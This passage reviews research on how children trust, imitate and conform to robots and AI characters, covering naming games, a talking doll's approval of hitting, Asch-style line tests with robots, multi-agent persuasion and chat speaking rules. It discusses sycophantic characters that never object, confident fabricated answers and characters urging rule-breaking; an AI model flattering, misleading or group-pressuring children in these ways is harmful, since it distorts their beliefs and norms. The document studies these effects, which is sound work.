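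Stower, Kappas and Sommer seem to have found the opposite. They showed online videos of a robot and a human together to 111 children aged 3 to 6. Each child saw one of three pairings: both accurate, only the human accurate, or only the robot accurate. When only one speaker had been accurate, children tended to side with that speaker. When both had been, they leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024) reported the result under the headline *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, which leaves out the condition that both had been accurate.

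The two studies set different tasks, so they conflict less than they appear to. Li and Yow's age difference came from comparing an inaccurate robot with an inaccurate human, which Stower and colleagues never did. In Stower and colleagues' study, children preferred the robot when both speakers had equally good records and they had to pick one. Something other than those records must have decided the choice, perhaps the robot's novelty or how much the child liked it. Children in Li and Yow's study could accept what an accurate robot told them without rejecting another speaker.

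The kind of error may matter too. An adult who calls a ball a shoe is behaving so strangely that a child may conclude she is joking. Stower and colleagues found that children picked out an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, as doing things on purpose. A 3-year-old who thinks the adult was being silly has a reason to believe her next time, whereas a robot that makes the same mistake may seem broken. This would explain why the younger children in Li and Yow's study forgave the adult, but this explanation is a guess that combines two studies.

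Age explains only part of the difference. The conference poster *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that 3-year-olds hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds followed the accurate robot. This fits Li's account. According to Dolan, older children in Stower and colleagues' study leaned more towards the human, especially when the human had been accurate. Greater reliance on accuracy would explain this when only the human was accurate, but not when the robot was accurate too.

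Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, when few preschoolers had probably talked with a capable machine. They expect children with more experience with smart machines to see robots as more knowledgeable. The human speaker in their study was also an adult, who has some authority over a 4-year-old. The results therefore can't show whom a child would believe if an AI character and another child disagreed, which is more likely in a game.

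### When a good partner starts making mistakes

An AI character often gives several good answers and then a bad one. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game built around this pattern, played by 168 American children aged 4 to 7. Each child guessed the names of eight strange objects with a partner, either the robot Nao or a woman called Anne. For each object, the partner suggested one of three possible names, and then the child chose one. A bell or buzzer sounded, and the screen showed the right name.

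Each partner's first four suggestions were right and the last four were wrong. After each wrong suggestion, some partners said they had made a mistake, some also apologised, and some pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". A child choosing at random would match the partner's suggestion a third of the time.

| Partner's record so far | Children who followed the next suggestion |
|---|---|
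| None | 61% (Anne), 62% (Nao) |
| Only right answers | 68–100% |
| Four right, one wrong | 57–68% |
| Four right, two wrong | 25–43%, but 7% if Anne had misled them on purpose |
| Four right, three wrong | 18–25%, but 11% if Anne had misled them on purpose |

The ranges cover groups of 28 children, with one group for each combination of partner and reaction. Most children followed a robot they knew nothing about. One error made little difference to how often children followed their partner, but after two errors, most groups did so about as often as if they were guessing.

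The 6- and 7-year-olds trusted their partners less than the 4- and 5-year-olds did, even while the partners were right. They were also harder on a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising. But they trusted a robot that apologised more than a woman who apologised, although this estimate is imprecise and comes from an exploratory analysis. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children took the woman's apology as mere politeness and the robot's as sincere. If the finding is right, it is a reason for caution about characters that apologise, because this robot went on to give another wrong answer every time.

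Believing the robot had a mind did not seem to affect children's trust much here. Children who thought Nao could think, or could tell good from bad, trusted it no more than others did, but those who thought it knew a lot of answers trusted it more. However, Geng and colleagues found that beliefs about agency helped explain how much younger children trusted a voice assistant, so the question remains open.

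### Facts and secrets

Knowing the names of things is no evidence that a speaker will keep a secret, but young children don't seem to completely separate believing what a speaker says from trusting the speaker with a secret. After the naming task, Stower and colleagues asked which speaker the child would rather tell a secret to, have as a friend or have as a teacher. According to Dolan, children tended to choose the robot, particularly when it had been the only accurate speaker. But they were not necessarily less keen to spend time with the robot when it had been wrong. A child may therefore continue to confide in an AI character after they stop believing its factual claims.

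Older children are more divided. Just over half of the 9- to 15-year-olds who met Robovie said they could trust it with a secret, and a larger share said it could be their friend. Both studies asked children what they would do rather than observing what they did. Few of the 9- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey said they would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, but that question is stricter because a child who tells a friend first can still tell a robot afterward.

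Keeping a secret also means something different for an AI character, because a child can't tell from her opinion of Grem who can read the stored conversation.

Children's trust also depends on the kind of information. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had a voice assistant and a human answer questions for 40 children aged 4 to 5 and 40 aged 7 to 8. The older children trusted the assistant more for facts and the human more for personal information about the experimenter. This is sensible because a voice assistant has access to many facts but has no obvious way to learn about a stranger in the room.

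In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but "a grownup" over a chatbot only 60%. Some based their choice on the source's credibility, and others on how comfortable they would feel with a person. The higher figure for doctors suggests that expertise counted for more than being human.

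Developers often give AI characters a caring persona, which may affect how much children like a character more than how much they believe it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) ran three experiments with 287 children aged 6 to 9. They showed the children Nao robots that differed only in colour, and described one as able to understand and remember things, another as able to feel happiness and love, and a third as able to feel hunger and pain.

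In the first experiment, children rated the robot with emotions as the nicest. When children in a later experiment had to choose which robot to trust on a factual matter, they preferred the one that could understand things. They showed no such preference when asked to copy a robot's social behaviour. Differences in children's ratings of the robots emerged between ages 7 and 8, so a 5-year-old may not separate kindness from knowledge this way. These robots also had only one of the two qualities each, whereas a chatbot shows both in the same sentence.

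### Errors that sound right

A language model's errors are harder to spot than a dog mistaken for an apple, because the model writes them as fluently as it writes correct answers. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an American class of eighth graders (usually aged 13 or 14) researching prophets for an assignment. They read in an AI-generated search result that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and they wrote it down.

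Dangol and colleagues review earlier work in which chatbots misled children of about this age. Middle-school students accepted a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the chatbot laid out its steps neatly. They also believed that scientific papers the chatbot had made up were real, because the titles and dates looked plausible. Teachers often tell children to look for worked steps and sources, but a language model can produce both without being right.

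Knowing the subject protects children better. Children aged 8 to 13 who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them. Younger children may be worse at noticing errors in general. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard found that, among children aged 7 to 14, the younger ones less often identified which of two speakers had made an error. However, these results cover only about half of the planned responses. The errors were also grammatical, so the result may reflect reading skill more than suspicion of chatbots.

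### What children build when they want a trustworthy chatbot

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 children and teenagers aged 7 to 18 build their own chatbots. The youngest 76 used ToyTalk, apparently in the same summer programme that Xiao and colleagues studied. The participants wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set sliders from 1 to 3, including one for confidence (how certain the chatbot should sound) and one for transparency (how openly it should explain its limits and reasoning). The table shows the average final settings for 119 chatbots.

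| Age of builders | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The teenagers made their chatbots sound less certain and be more open about their limits. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger children may see a chatbot that sounds certain as more trustworthy. Something other than age could also explain the difference, because the three groups attended different programmes (a summer school, a camp and an online course) and the oldest group built only 17 chatbots.

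Some of the confidence was also deliberate. Of 34 hobby chatbots built by the 10- to 13-year-olds, five were designed to give wrong answers and five talked nonsense. One builder turned confidence "way up" for a chatbot meant to be wrong, but set it to medium for a study helper so that the helper would accept correction. This child clearly understood that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. But these joke chatbots don't explain the whole age difference, because the younger group also gave its academic chatbots more confidence than the teenagers gave theirs (2.69 against 2.13).

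Another child built one chatbot to be wrong and one to be right, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. That use of the word is reasonable for the builder, who knows which is which, but dangerous for a friend who uses the one built to be wrong without knowing its purpose.

The chatbots often failed by this standard too. Ozturk and colleagues used another AI model to grade 1,568 exchanges with 61 of the chatbots, and only 45% of the replies adequately served the purpose the builder had written. The hobby chatbots built by 10- to 13-year-olds followed their designs least closely.

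The youngest group's trust in a chatbot could depend on how its character behaved in a story. A teacher reported that children would not trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. Ozturk and colleagues did not interview this age group, so they heard such remarks only from teachers.

The children most often revised their chatbots' rules, which they saw as a way to prevent mistakes. One camper added an instruction to always double-check information and said it "helped a lot", because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. A chatbot could produce those words without checking anything. The software may also have encouraged children to believe that clear instructions make a chatbot accurate. To give everyone some errors to find, it secretly replaced replies with fluent but wrong ones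 whenever a child's instructions were too vague, and stopped once the instructions improved. An ordinary chatbot can follow clear instructions and still get a fact wrong.

Surveys before and after the programmes showed that the two older groups felt they knew more about AI's made-up answers by the end. Ozturk and colleagues point out that children who understood the problem still built very confident chatbots. The researchers doubt that teaching children that AI can be wrong is enough to make them check its answers.

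### What gets children to check

Children check an AI's answer more readily when they already have their own. Dangol and colleagues had 21 children aged 6 to 11 solve puzzles by working out how one grid of coloured squares turned into another. The children then asked GPT-4o to solve the same puzzle, compared its grid with theirs, and could ask for an explanation. Even those who could not yet read fluently quickly saw when the model was wrong. The study had no text-only version, so it isn't clear how much the pictures helped and how much came from having solved the puzzle first. Children also can't compare answers this way for most questions they bring to a chatbot, because they can't answer those questions themselves.

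In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), 12 children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game. Here too, each child read a card of facts and made a judgement before hearing from an AI partner. The AI then gave a partly wrong suggestion, and the child could accept it, look for evidence or question it. In the 11 usable sessions, five children questioned the AI, three looked for evidence and one accepted the suggestion. The other two made no choice, and one of them had stopped earlier.

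Questioning did not always involve much checking. Of the five children who questioned the AI, three explained what was wrong with the idea, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one simply disagreed. The game also made doubt unusually easy, because the children had just read the relevant facts and were asked whether they believed the AI. Ordinary chats don't include these steps, so the share of children who check unprompted is probably far lower than the eight out of 11 who were sceptical here.

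Liu and colleagues varied the AI's manner as well. One version talked like a partner ("Let's take a look together"), one like a tool, and one switched between the two. The switching version kept a running trust score, calculated as

T(now) = λ × T(before) + (1 − λ) × S

where S rates the child's latest words, choices, behaviour and response time, and λ sets how much the past counts. If the score suggested that a child was relying on the AI too much, the AI became more tool-like and offered more evidence. If the child seemed to be losing interest, it became friendlier.

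All four children who used the partner-like version questioned it, which is some reason to doubt that a friendly manner makes children reluctant to disagree. But the groups were tiny. Only two children completed usable sessions with the switching version, and the reported outcomes for the tool-like version add up to five children in a group of four. The children had also only just met the partner-like version. A child may find it harder to contradict a character she has talked to for months, or several characters that all give the same wrong answer.

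Teachers can give children chances to check a character's answers that an ordinary chat lacks. In the summer programme that Xiao and colleagues studied, teachers could switch on a mode in which the children's own toys gave wrong answers, and children aged 7 to 9 then checked the answers against a text they had been reading. A child can do this without already knowing the answer, as long as she knows where to look it up. The exercise also lets her find mistakes made by a character she designed herself, alongside classmates doing the same.

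## How AI characters pass on norms and exert group pressure

The experiments on trust mostly tested whether children believe what a character tells them about the world. Children also learn from others how they ought to behave, and a character can influence this without stating any facts. A norm is a shared rule about what one ought to do that members of a group expect each other to follow. Psychologists separate conventional norms, such as waiting in line, from moral norms, such as not hitting. A group could have settled on a different convention. *The emergence of human prosociality* gives the example of which side of the street people drive on. Most people, however, think hitting is wrong even when no rule forbids it.

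A child could pick up a norm from an AI character in several ways:

- Imitation: the character always taps the box before opening it, and the child starts doing so too.
- Instruction: it tells her that players must say "please" before they take a card.
- Approval or disapproval: it laughs when she teases another player, or it objects.
- Conformity to a majority: three characters call a move fair, and she goes along with them.

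Disapproval seems to matter a lot when children play together. Neuroscience News describes a study of 376 children aged 5 to 8 from eight societies on four continents. Researchers taught half of them to sort blocks by colour and the other half to sort by shape, then paired them so that one child played while the other watched. The watching child stepped in more often when the player seemed to be using the wrong rule, and the more often the watcher stepped in, the more likely the player was to change. The machine experiments described below deal mostly with copying, approval and majorities, and less with a character that objects.

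### Copying needless actions

Children readily copy actions that serve no visible purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. In the usual test, someone demonstrates how to get a reward out of a transparent box but includes a useless step. Researchers first saw 3- and 4-year-olds copy the useless step. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave it out, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Over-imitation helps children learn conventions, because many conventions, such as clinking glasses before drinking, look pointless to a newcomer.

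In *Preschoolers’ Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020) tested whether 5- and 6-year-olds would copy a robot's unnecessary actions. The children watched videos of either a woman or a Nao robot taking a golden marble out of a box. In the first video, the model moved a lever and pressed a button, neither of which had any effect, before fetching the marble with a magnetic rod. In the second, the model used only the rod, and in the third, the model used the lever and button again. After each video, the experimenter told the child to get a marble any way they liked, then left the room.

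| What the video showed | Children who moved the lever or pressed the button after watching the woman | After watching the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, button and rod | 24 of 29 (83%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Rod only | 10 of 29 (34%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Lever, button and rod again | 23 of 29 (79%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |

Among 44 children who saw no video, 12 (27%) touched the lever or button anyway. The small differences between the robot and the woman could easily be due to chance.

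By the stage shown in the last row, the children had seen that the rod was enough, and most had just used it that way themselves. They still went back to the lever and button, although nobody in the room expected them to. Schleihauf and colleagues think the children either wanted to bond with the model or were following a simple social rule, "I will do what you do". The procedure may have suggested this rule, since the experimenter announced each new video as the model's turn and then gave the child a turn.

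Other studies found a weaker effect. *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans* states its main result in its title. The children were aged 4 to 6, according to AllPsych's *Children Will Imitate Robots*, which appears to describe the same experiment. One proposed explanation is that children copy more faithfully when the model seems socially available. Schleihauf's robot greeted the child, introduced itself and asked whether she was watching, so it may have seemed more available than most. Familiarity may also increase imitation. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* reports that toddlers aged 1 to 3 imitated robots less often than humans, but did so more if they had interacted more with the robot beforehand. A child might therefore copy a toy she has owned for months more than a robot she met that morning, though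 none of these studies tested that.

### A doll that approves of hitting

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking toy could change what children consider right. Each of the 40 children, aged 4 to 10, first used a tablet to judge five actions as "OK" or "not OK". Two were moral questions (teasing and hitting another child) and three were about conventions (taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare).

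Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a little girl. A researcher secretly supplied its speech from a phone. Another 14 children played with an adult who acted silly and lost at least half the games, and 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the questions again. The doll or the adult answered first and said everything was OK, but did not argue if the child disagreed.

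Across the three groups, children switched from "not OK" to "OK" 25% of the time. Children with the adult switched more than those without a partner on the conventional questions, but not reliably more on the moral ones. This fits earlier research in which preschoolers gave in to other people more easily on conventions. By contrast, children with the doll switched more than those without a partner on the moral questions (p = 0.033), but not reliably more on the conventional ones (p = 0.142).

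This result would be alarming if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Twelve children answering two moral questions each gave at most 24 answers, so a few changed answers could produce it. Williams and colleagues also compared the doll and the adult only with the group that had no partner, not with each other. Finding a reliable difference in only one of these comparisons doesn't establish that dolls and adults affect children differently.

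Some of the children may also have been testing the doll to see what would happen. A child called Jamie stared at Cayla after it approved of teasing, and chose "not OK". When Cayla approved of the next thing too, Jamie looked at it again and then chose "OK" for that question and the two after it. A child who changes an answer to test the doll may still have the same opinion about hitting.

The doll was much less persuasive when it encouraged the children to disobey. A researcher gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside and asked them not to open it yet. Some children had no partner; the doll or the adult urged the others to look inside, once a minute for five minutes. Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. The children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than those with no partner (4 minutes 53 seconds).

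Several children told Cayla off. A boy called Casey said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," moved the box away and reminded the doll that the researcher had told them to wait. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children saw Cayla as a younger child who still had to learn the rules, much as the children in Washington placed the Curio toys in pre-K. A character that seems younger than the child may lack the authority to give permission. The stakes also differed between the two tasks, because tapping "OK" on a tablet broke no rule, while opening the box meant disobeying an adult who was about to return.

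### Three robots and a line

Cayla was one voice, whereas conformity research usually puts one person against a group, following experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch began publishing in 1951. Asch asked male college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others at the table were secretly working for him and all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with the group on 32% of those rounds, although a quarter of the students never did.

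Psychologists distinguish two reasons people conform to a group. In informational conformity, a person takes the others' answers as evidence, usually because the task is unclear. In normative conformity, a person can see that the others are wrong but agrees in public to be accepted. Asch meant his line-comparison task to be easy enough that people would conform only for the second reason.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with robots. They tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at their school near Plymouth, England. Twenty-one judged the lines alone, and 22 judged them at a table with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall and with its own name, voice and eye colour. The experimenter told the children it was an "eye test" and made eye contact with both the robots and the child. On each round the robots said their answers aloud,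 one after another, and the child answered last. Sometimes a robot looked at the child for a second and a half after answering. As in Asch's version, the robots were wrong on 12 rounds and right on six.

The same researchers tested 60 adults aged 18 to 69. Twenty worked alone, 20 sat with three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 sat with the three robots. The adults who sat with people made more mistakes than those who worked alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect.

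The children followed the robots to some extent. According to the University of Plymouth, they got 87% right when alone and 75% right with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers with the robots matched the robots' answers. On the six rounds where the robots were right, children with robots did no worse than children alone, so distraction alone does not explain the lower scores.

The university gives these percentages for the test in general, but they fit the 12 rounds on which the robots were wrong. The statistics that Vollmer and colleagues report for matching answers correspond to 65 wrong answers, 48 of which matched the robots'. The 22 children gave 264 answers on those rounds, so about 25% were wrong. That is an average of about three wrong answers per child, about two of which matched the robots'.

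| Average per child, over the 12 rounds when the robots were wrong | Alone | With the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Wrong | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Wrong and the same as the robots | – | 2.2 |

With the robots, children gave an average of about 1.4 fewer right answers out of 12 than they did alone. Some of the 2.2 answers that matched the robots' were accidental mistakes rather than yielding, because each round had only two wrong lines and a child who slipped would often have picked the robots' line by chance. If half of the 1.6 mistakes that children made alone would have matched in this way, accidents explain about 0.8 of the matches, and the remaining 1.4 account for practically the whole drop.

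The effect is real but modest, since the children still gave the right answer three times out of four when all three robots were against them. The averages don't show whether most children gave way once or twice or a few gave way almost every time. The same calculation for the adults with human companions gives about 1.5 matching answers each, fewer than the children gave with robots. But the children found the lines harder to begin with, so this difference doesn't mean that robots sway children more than people sway adults.

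### Informed, polite or afraid to stand out

Vollmer and colleagues read the result as normative conformity because the right answer was plain to see, but the children got about one in eight answers wrong even when they were alone. On some rounds, a child may therefore have been unsure and taken the robots' answer as a clue. A 7-year-old could reasonably suppose that a robot sees well, particularly in a task called an eye test. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask how well the children thought the robots could see.

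The robots' poor record counts against this explanation. They were wrong in two-thirds of the rounds, and the 4- to 7-year-olds in Flanagan and colleagues' naming game mostly stopped following a partner after two mistakes. If the children in Plymouth were using the robots as a source of information, they should have stopped following them early. The published analysis combines all the rounds, so it doesn't show whether they did.

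Repeatedly contradicting all three robots may also have felt rude to the children, because the robots had names and the experimenter treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots and seemed to take them seriously. They argue that this would still be peer pressure, since robots normally belong to someone. The adult's possible influence matters for AI characters, though, because a child alone with an app has no experimenter beside her.

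If the children conformed because they feared standing out, that would be the closest match to what happens among classmates. They answered last, aloud, in front of three robots and an adult. When Asch's participants wrote their answers down privately, they tended to resist the group. Having the children also answer privately would have helped to separate fear and politeness from uncertainty about the answer, but the experiment didn't include this. It also didn't include a group of children giving wrong answers, because that would have required several child actors. The results therefore can't show whether three robots influence a child more or less than three classmates would.

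In the marble box study, children who were alone in the room copied a robot on a screen. My Friend Cayla, a single doll without a group, may have shifted some children's answers. These findings suggest that fear alone can't explain how machines influence children. The Plymouth children probably had mixed reasons, which may have differed from child to child.

It is also uncertain why the adults resisted. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that children may see small robots as being on their own level, while adults don't. The researchers raised the robots' seats for the adults, but a higher seat doesn't make a robot look like an adult.

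Adults don't always resist. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies with different results. In one, adults followed three robots in a picture game that had no right answer, until the robots lost their credibility. In another, 119 people aged 19 to 24 judged lines in a simulated video call with seven robots, and about half conformed at least once, mostly in the first half of the session. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) also lists experiments on both sides. The contrast between children and adults in Vollmer's title holds for small robots and easy line judgments, but may not hold for a fluent chatbot and a question about who was unfair to whom.

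### Several AI agents against one adult

The robots in these experiments recited answers. Characters that run on a language model can also argue, and a developer can easily put several of them in one chat. Two experiments have tested how this affects people, but both included only adults.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 94 people discussed two social issues, such as whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and the opposite side on the other. The arguments stayed the same however many agents there were.

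People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved towards the agents' view by about half a point on a six-point scale. People who faced a single disagreeing agent moved slightly the other way. Five agents had no greater effect than three, and some participants in that group resisted changing their view. When the researchers analysed the two issues separately, the effect appeared on only one.

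Participants' own accounts suggest that they felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents. One of 31 people with a single agent mentioned such pressure, compared with four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five. One compared the five agents to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But participants did not find larger groups more informative, which was sensible because agents that run on the same model are not independent sources. The two children in Lilo's quarrel, for instance, are one model with two sets of instructions. A child who doesn't know this could take their agreement as evidence.

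In the second experiment, the questions had right answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 adults to predict, for example, whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants guessed, read advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI eased the pressure, as one dissenter did in Asch's experiments, but wide disagreement confused people.

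Persuasion can affect people who aren't its target. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes earlier research in which watching two robots reach an agreement affected people's confidence in an opinion they had already given. Children in a group chat with several AI characters would often see the characters reach agreement in this way.

Children might yield more than these adults did. Vollmer's results point that way, and in Song and colleagues' study, younger adults in the three-agent group shifted more than older ones. But the children who scolded Cayla were not easily impressed, and others might find five arguing chatbots tedious or silly.

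### When the robot breaks a rule

Casey's scolding raises the question of whether children hold machines to the group's norms as well as learn norms from them. Children start enforcing rules on others early. Medical Xpress (2012) describes an experiment in which an adult showed 2- and 3-year-olds an action called "daxing". A puppet then announced that it would dax but did something else, and many of the children objected. Because the children lost nothing by the puppet's mistake, psychologists often take such protests as a sign that a child cares about the rule itself.

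Children's objections can also depend on who broke the rule. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* reviews research in which three-year-olds protested equally against anyone who did harm, but objected more to a broken game rule when the culprit belonged to their own group. If this carries over to machines, a child who corrects a robot's cheating at cards may be treating it as one of the players, while one who lets it pass may think the rules don't apply to it.

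There is some evidence that preschoolers apply conventions to robots. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, told 36 children in Changsha, China (average age 5.7), about people and robots that queued properly or pushed in, and tidied up or left a mess. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading for some of these characters, decided whether to divert it towards others, and rated how appropriate their choice was. Their ratings were similar whether the characters were robots or people.

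In a second study, about moral conduct, preschoolers thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. The difference between the two studies' results was not statistically reliable. Asking children whom a car should hit is also poorly suited to finding out what they think of queue-jumping, and none of the children had the chance to tell a robot to wait its turn.

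Real robots do many things that children can object to. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* describes a primary-school classroom where children taught a robot arithmetic, and it classes many of the robot's technical faults as breaches of social norms. The robot interrupted one child's answer with "Now we continue to play!" and made remarks unrelated to what the children were saying, which would seem rude in a person.

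However, a child's protest against a robot doesn't prove that the child has a norm in mind. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that children in the puppet experiments may just have expected to see the familiar action and been annoyed when they didn't. On this account, they say "No!" or "must" because they have learned that such words change what others do. The argument is stronger for machines, since a child who wants a toy to work has a practical reason to correct it. Casey's correction of the doll is harder to explain this way, because he gained nothing by it and gave the researcher's instruction as his reason.

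### A character that never objects

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, could teach children norms by leaving out the disapproval they get from each other. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested a sycophantic character with children.

Suppose an 8-year-old tells a companion character that she kept a classmate out of a game because he is slow. Another child might call that mean, and she would have to defend herself or think again. A sycophantic character would say that it understands and that she deserves to have fun. She has then told someone who seems friendly what she did and heard no objection. If this happens often, she may come to think that leaving slow players out is acceptable, even though the character never stated that as a rule.

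The coloured-blocks study supports the first part of this argument, since players who met more objections were more likely to change. The evidence from the doll, Cayla, slightly supports the second part. Cayla never argued with a child and approved of everything, and some children became more willing to call hitting or teasing OK. But Cayla commented on imaginary cases, while a sycophantic companion would approve of something the child had actually done, which might matter more to the child.

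Agreement from several characters might push a child further. Song and colleagues found that adults' views became more extreme when five agents agreed with them than when three did. Results with a single agent did not differ reliably from either, so the effect does not clearly grow with the number of agents. The study also had no group that thought about the issue without agents, and people may harden their views just by discussing them.

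There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. A child may not care what the character approves of if she sees it as a younger playmate who doesn't know the rules. She also has parents, teachers and classmates who do object, and the character can respond only to what she chooses to tell it. She could also learn a narrower rule, such as that she can be rude to a chatbot, and not apply it to people. The risk seems greatest for a child who discusses most of her quarrels only with the character.

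### Teaching helpful conduct

Machines that can sway children towards a wrong answer can presumably also sway them towards a good one. Vollmer and colleagues mention health care and education as places where conformity could help, and the University of Plymouth says that its earlier work with robots helped diabetic children accept their condition. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which robots encouraged curiosity in children, or the belief that ability grows with effort. Tsuchiya and Baba review research in which groups of AI personas who shared adult participants' identity promoted donating. None of this shows that an AI character has made children kinder to each other, but the means are the same as in the experiments above, and a robot can model washing hands before a snack at least as well as moving a useless lever.

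The influence works just as well when the machine is wrong. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students (average age 17.7) discuss eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a robot. The robot argued for the right answer on six questions and the wrong one on two. The researchers used a separate test to estimate how well each student should have done. They concluded that the robot moved 75% of the students away from that level, upwards when it was right and downwards when it was wrong.

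Sounding certain rather than unsure raised students' agreement with the robot from 71% to 94% of cases. Students with more experience of language models were easier to sway, particularly on the two questions where the robot was wrong. The students in this study were older and had studied the subject, and the robot gave them arguments, so their agreement is closer to persuasion than to conformity.

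Unlike answers about circuits, which a teacher can check, some social norms are disputed. People widely agree that children shouldn't tease or hit, but families differ on whether a child should always forgive, tell an adult or hit back. A company that writes a character to teach norms chooses them for every child who uses it, usually without the parents seeing the instructions. Conformity is also a poor way to learn norms. A child who shares because three characters shared may stop when they are gone, whereas one who has argued about sharing with a friend has had to find a reason.

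A character that makes mistakes and lets the child correct it might avoid some of this. When Cayla told Casey that he could look in the box, he had to explain the rule to Cayla. But nobody designed Cayla's bad advice as a lesson, and it may have shifted some answers about hitting.

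## What an AI member changes in a game, a class or a group chat

The robots in Plymouth answered before the child on every round because the experiment required it. In an ordinary game, lesson or group chat, children decide when to speak, while an AI member follows a rule its developers wrote. That rule affects how much the AI talks, which children it answers and who gets a chance to join in. The two most detailed studies below placed one child among several AI characters, so we learn more from them about the child than about how an AI changes a group of children.

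### Who can summon it, what it reads and when it speaks

The simplest rule for an AI member is to respond only when someone asks. Meta AI works this way in WhatsApp groups. Every member sees its answer, so one child can bring the AI into everyone's conversation.

ChatGPT's group chats used a looser rule, in which the program followed the conversation and decided from the context whether to reply, according to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*. Members could also make it answer by writing its name, and it could react with emojis. An AI that decides when to reply has to read every message, including those that children meant only for each other. OpenAI is now closing the feature, and nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

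A third kind of rule depends on what the child is doing. *Peers4U* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four virtual classmates who discuss mathematics with one child on a tablet. If the child sends a message, a classmate replies. The classmates keep quiet while she is recording speech, building a solution or replaying someone else's. If she does nothing for a while, one of them raises a new topic or continues the last one. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the weakness of this rule is that a silent child may be bored, shy or just thinking.

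Older children want to control these settings themselves. *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day summer camp where 24 students aged 11 to 14 solved problems in groups with and without AI peers, then designed their ideal AI peer. They wanted to decide when it spoke, how much it said and what kind of help it gave, and they preferred hints and checks to finished answers. They also wanted it to be good at mathematics but to defer to them. Few classmates would accept those terms, so the students were describing a deferential expert rather than a peer. The camp had no AI tutor for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have liked a tutor just as much.

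### How the speaking rule sets the share of talk

Suppose the children in a chat write 100 messages and the AI replies once to each. It then writes 100 of the 200 messages, or half, whether the group has two children or twenty. If it replies to one message in ten, it writes 10 of 110, about an eleventh. In general, an AI side that writes r messages for each message from a child has a share of

r / (1 + r)

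| AI messages for each child's message | AI share of all messages |
|---|---|
| 1 for every 10 | 9% |
| 1 for every 5 | 17% |
| 1 for every 3 | 25% |
| 1 for every 1 | 50% |
| 3 for every 1 (three characters that answer everything) | 75% |

Group size affects only what counts as an equal share. In a group of five children and one AI, an equal share is a sixth of the messages, which the AI reaches by answering every fifth message from the children. If it answers all of them, it writes as many messages as the five children combined.

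In Lilo, the practice chat about a birthday party, the AI characters wrote 675 messages (72%) and the children wrote 261 (28%). Each chat had four speakers, so the child's share was slightly more than an equal quarter. Writing more would not have raised that share much, because the characters would have replied more too. Some children complained that, unlike in a real chat, they couldn't send two messages in a row before a character answered.

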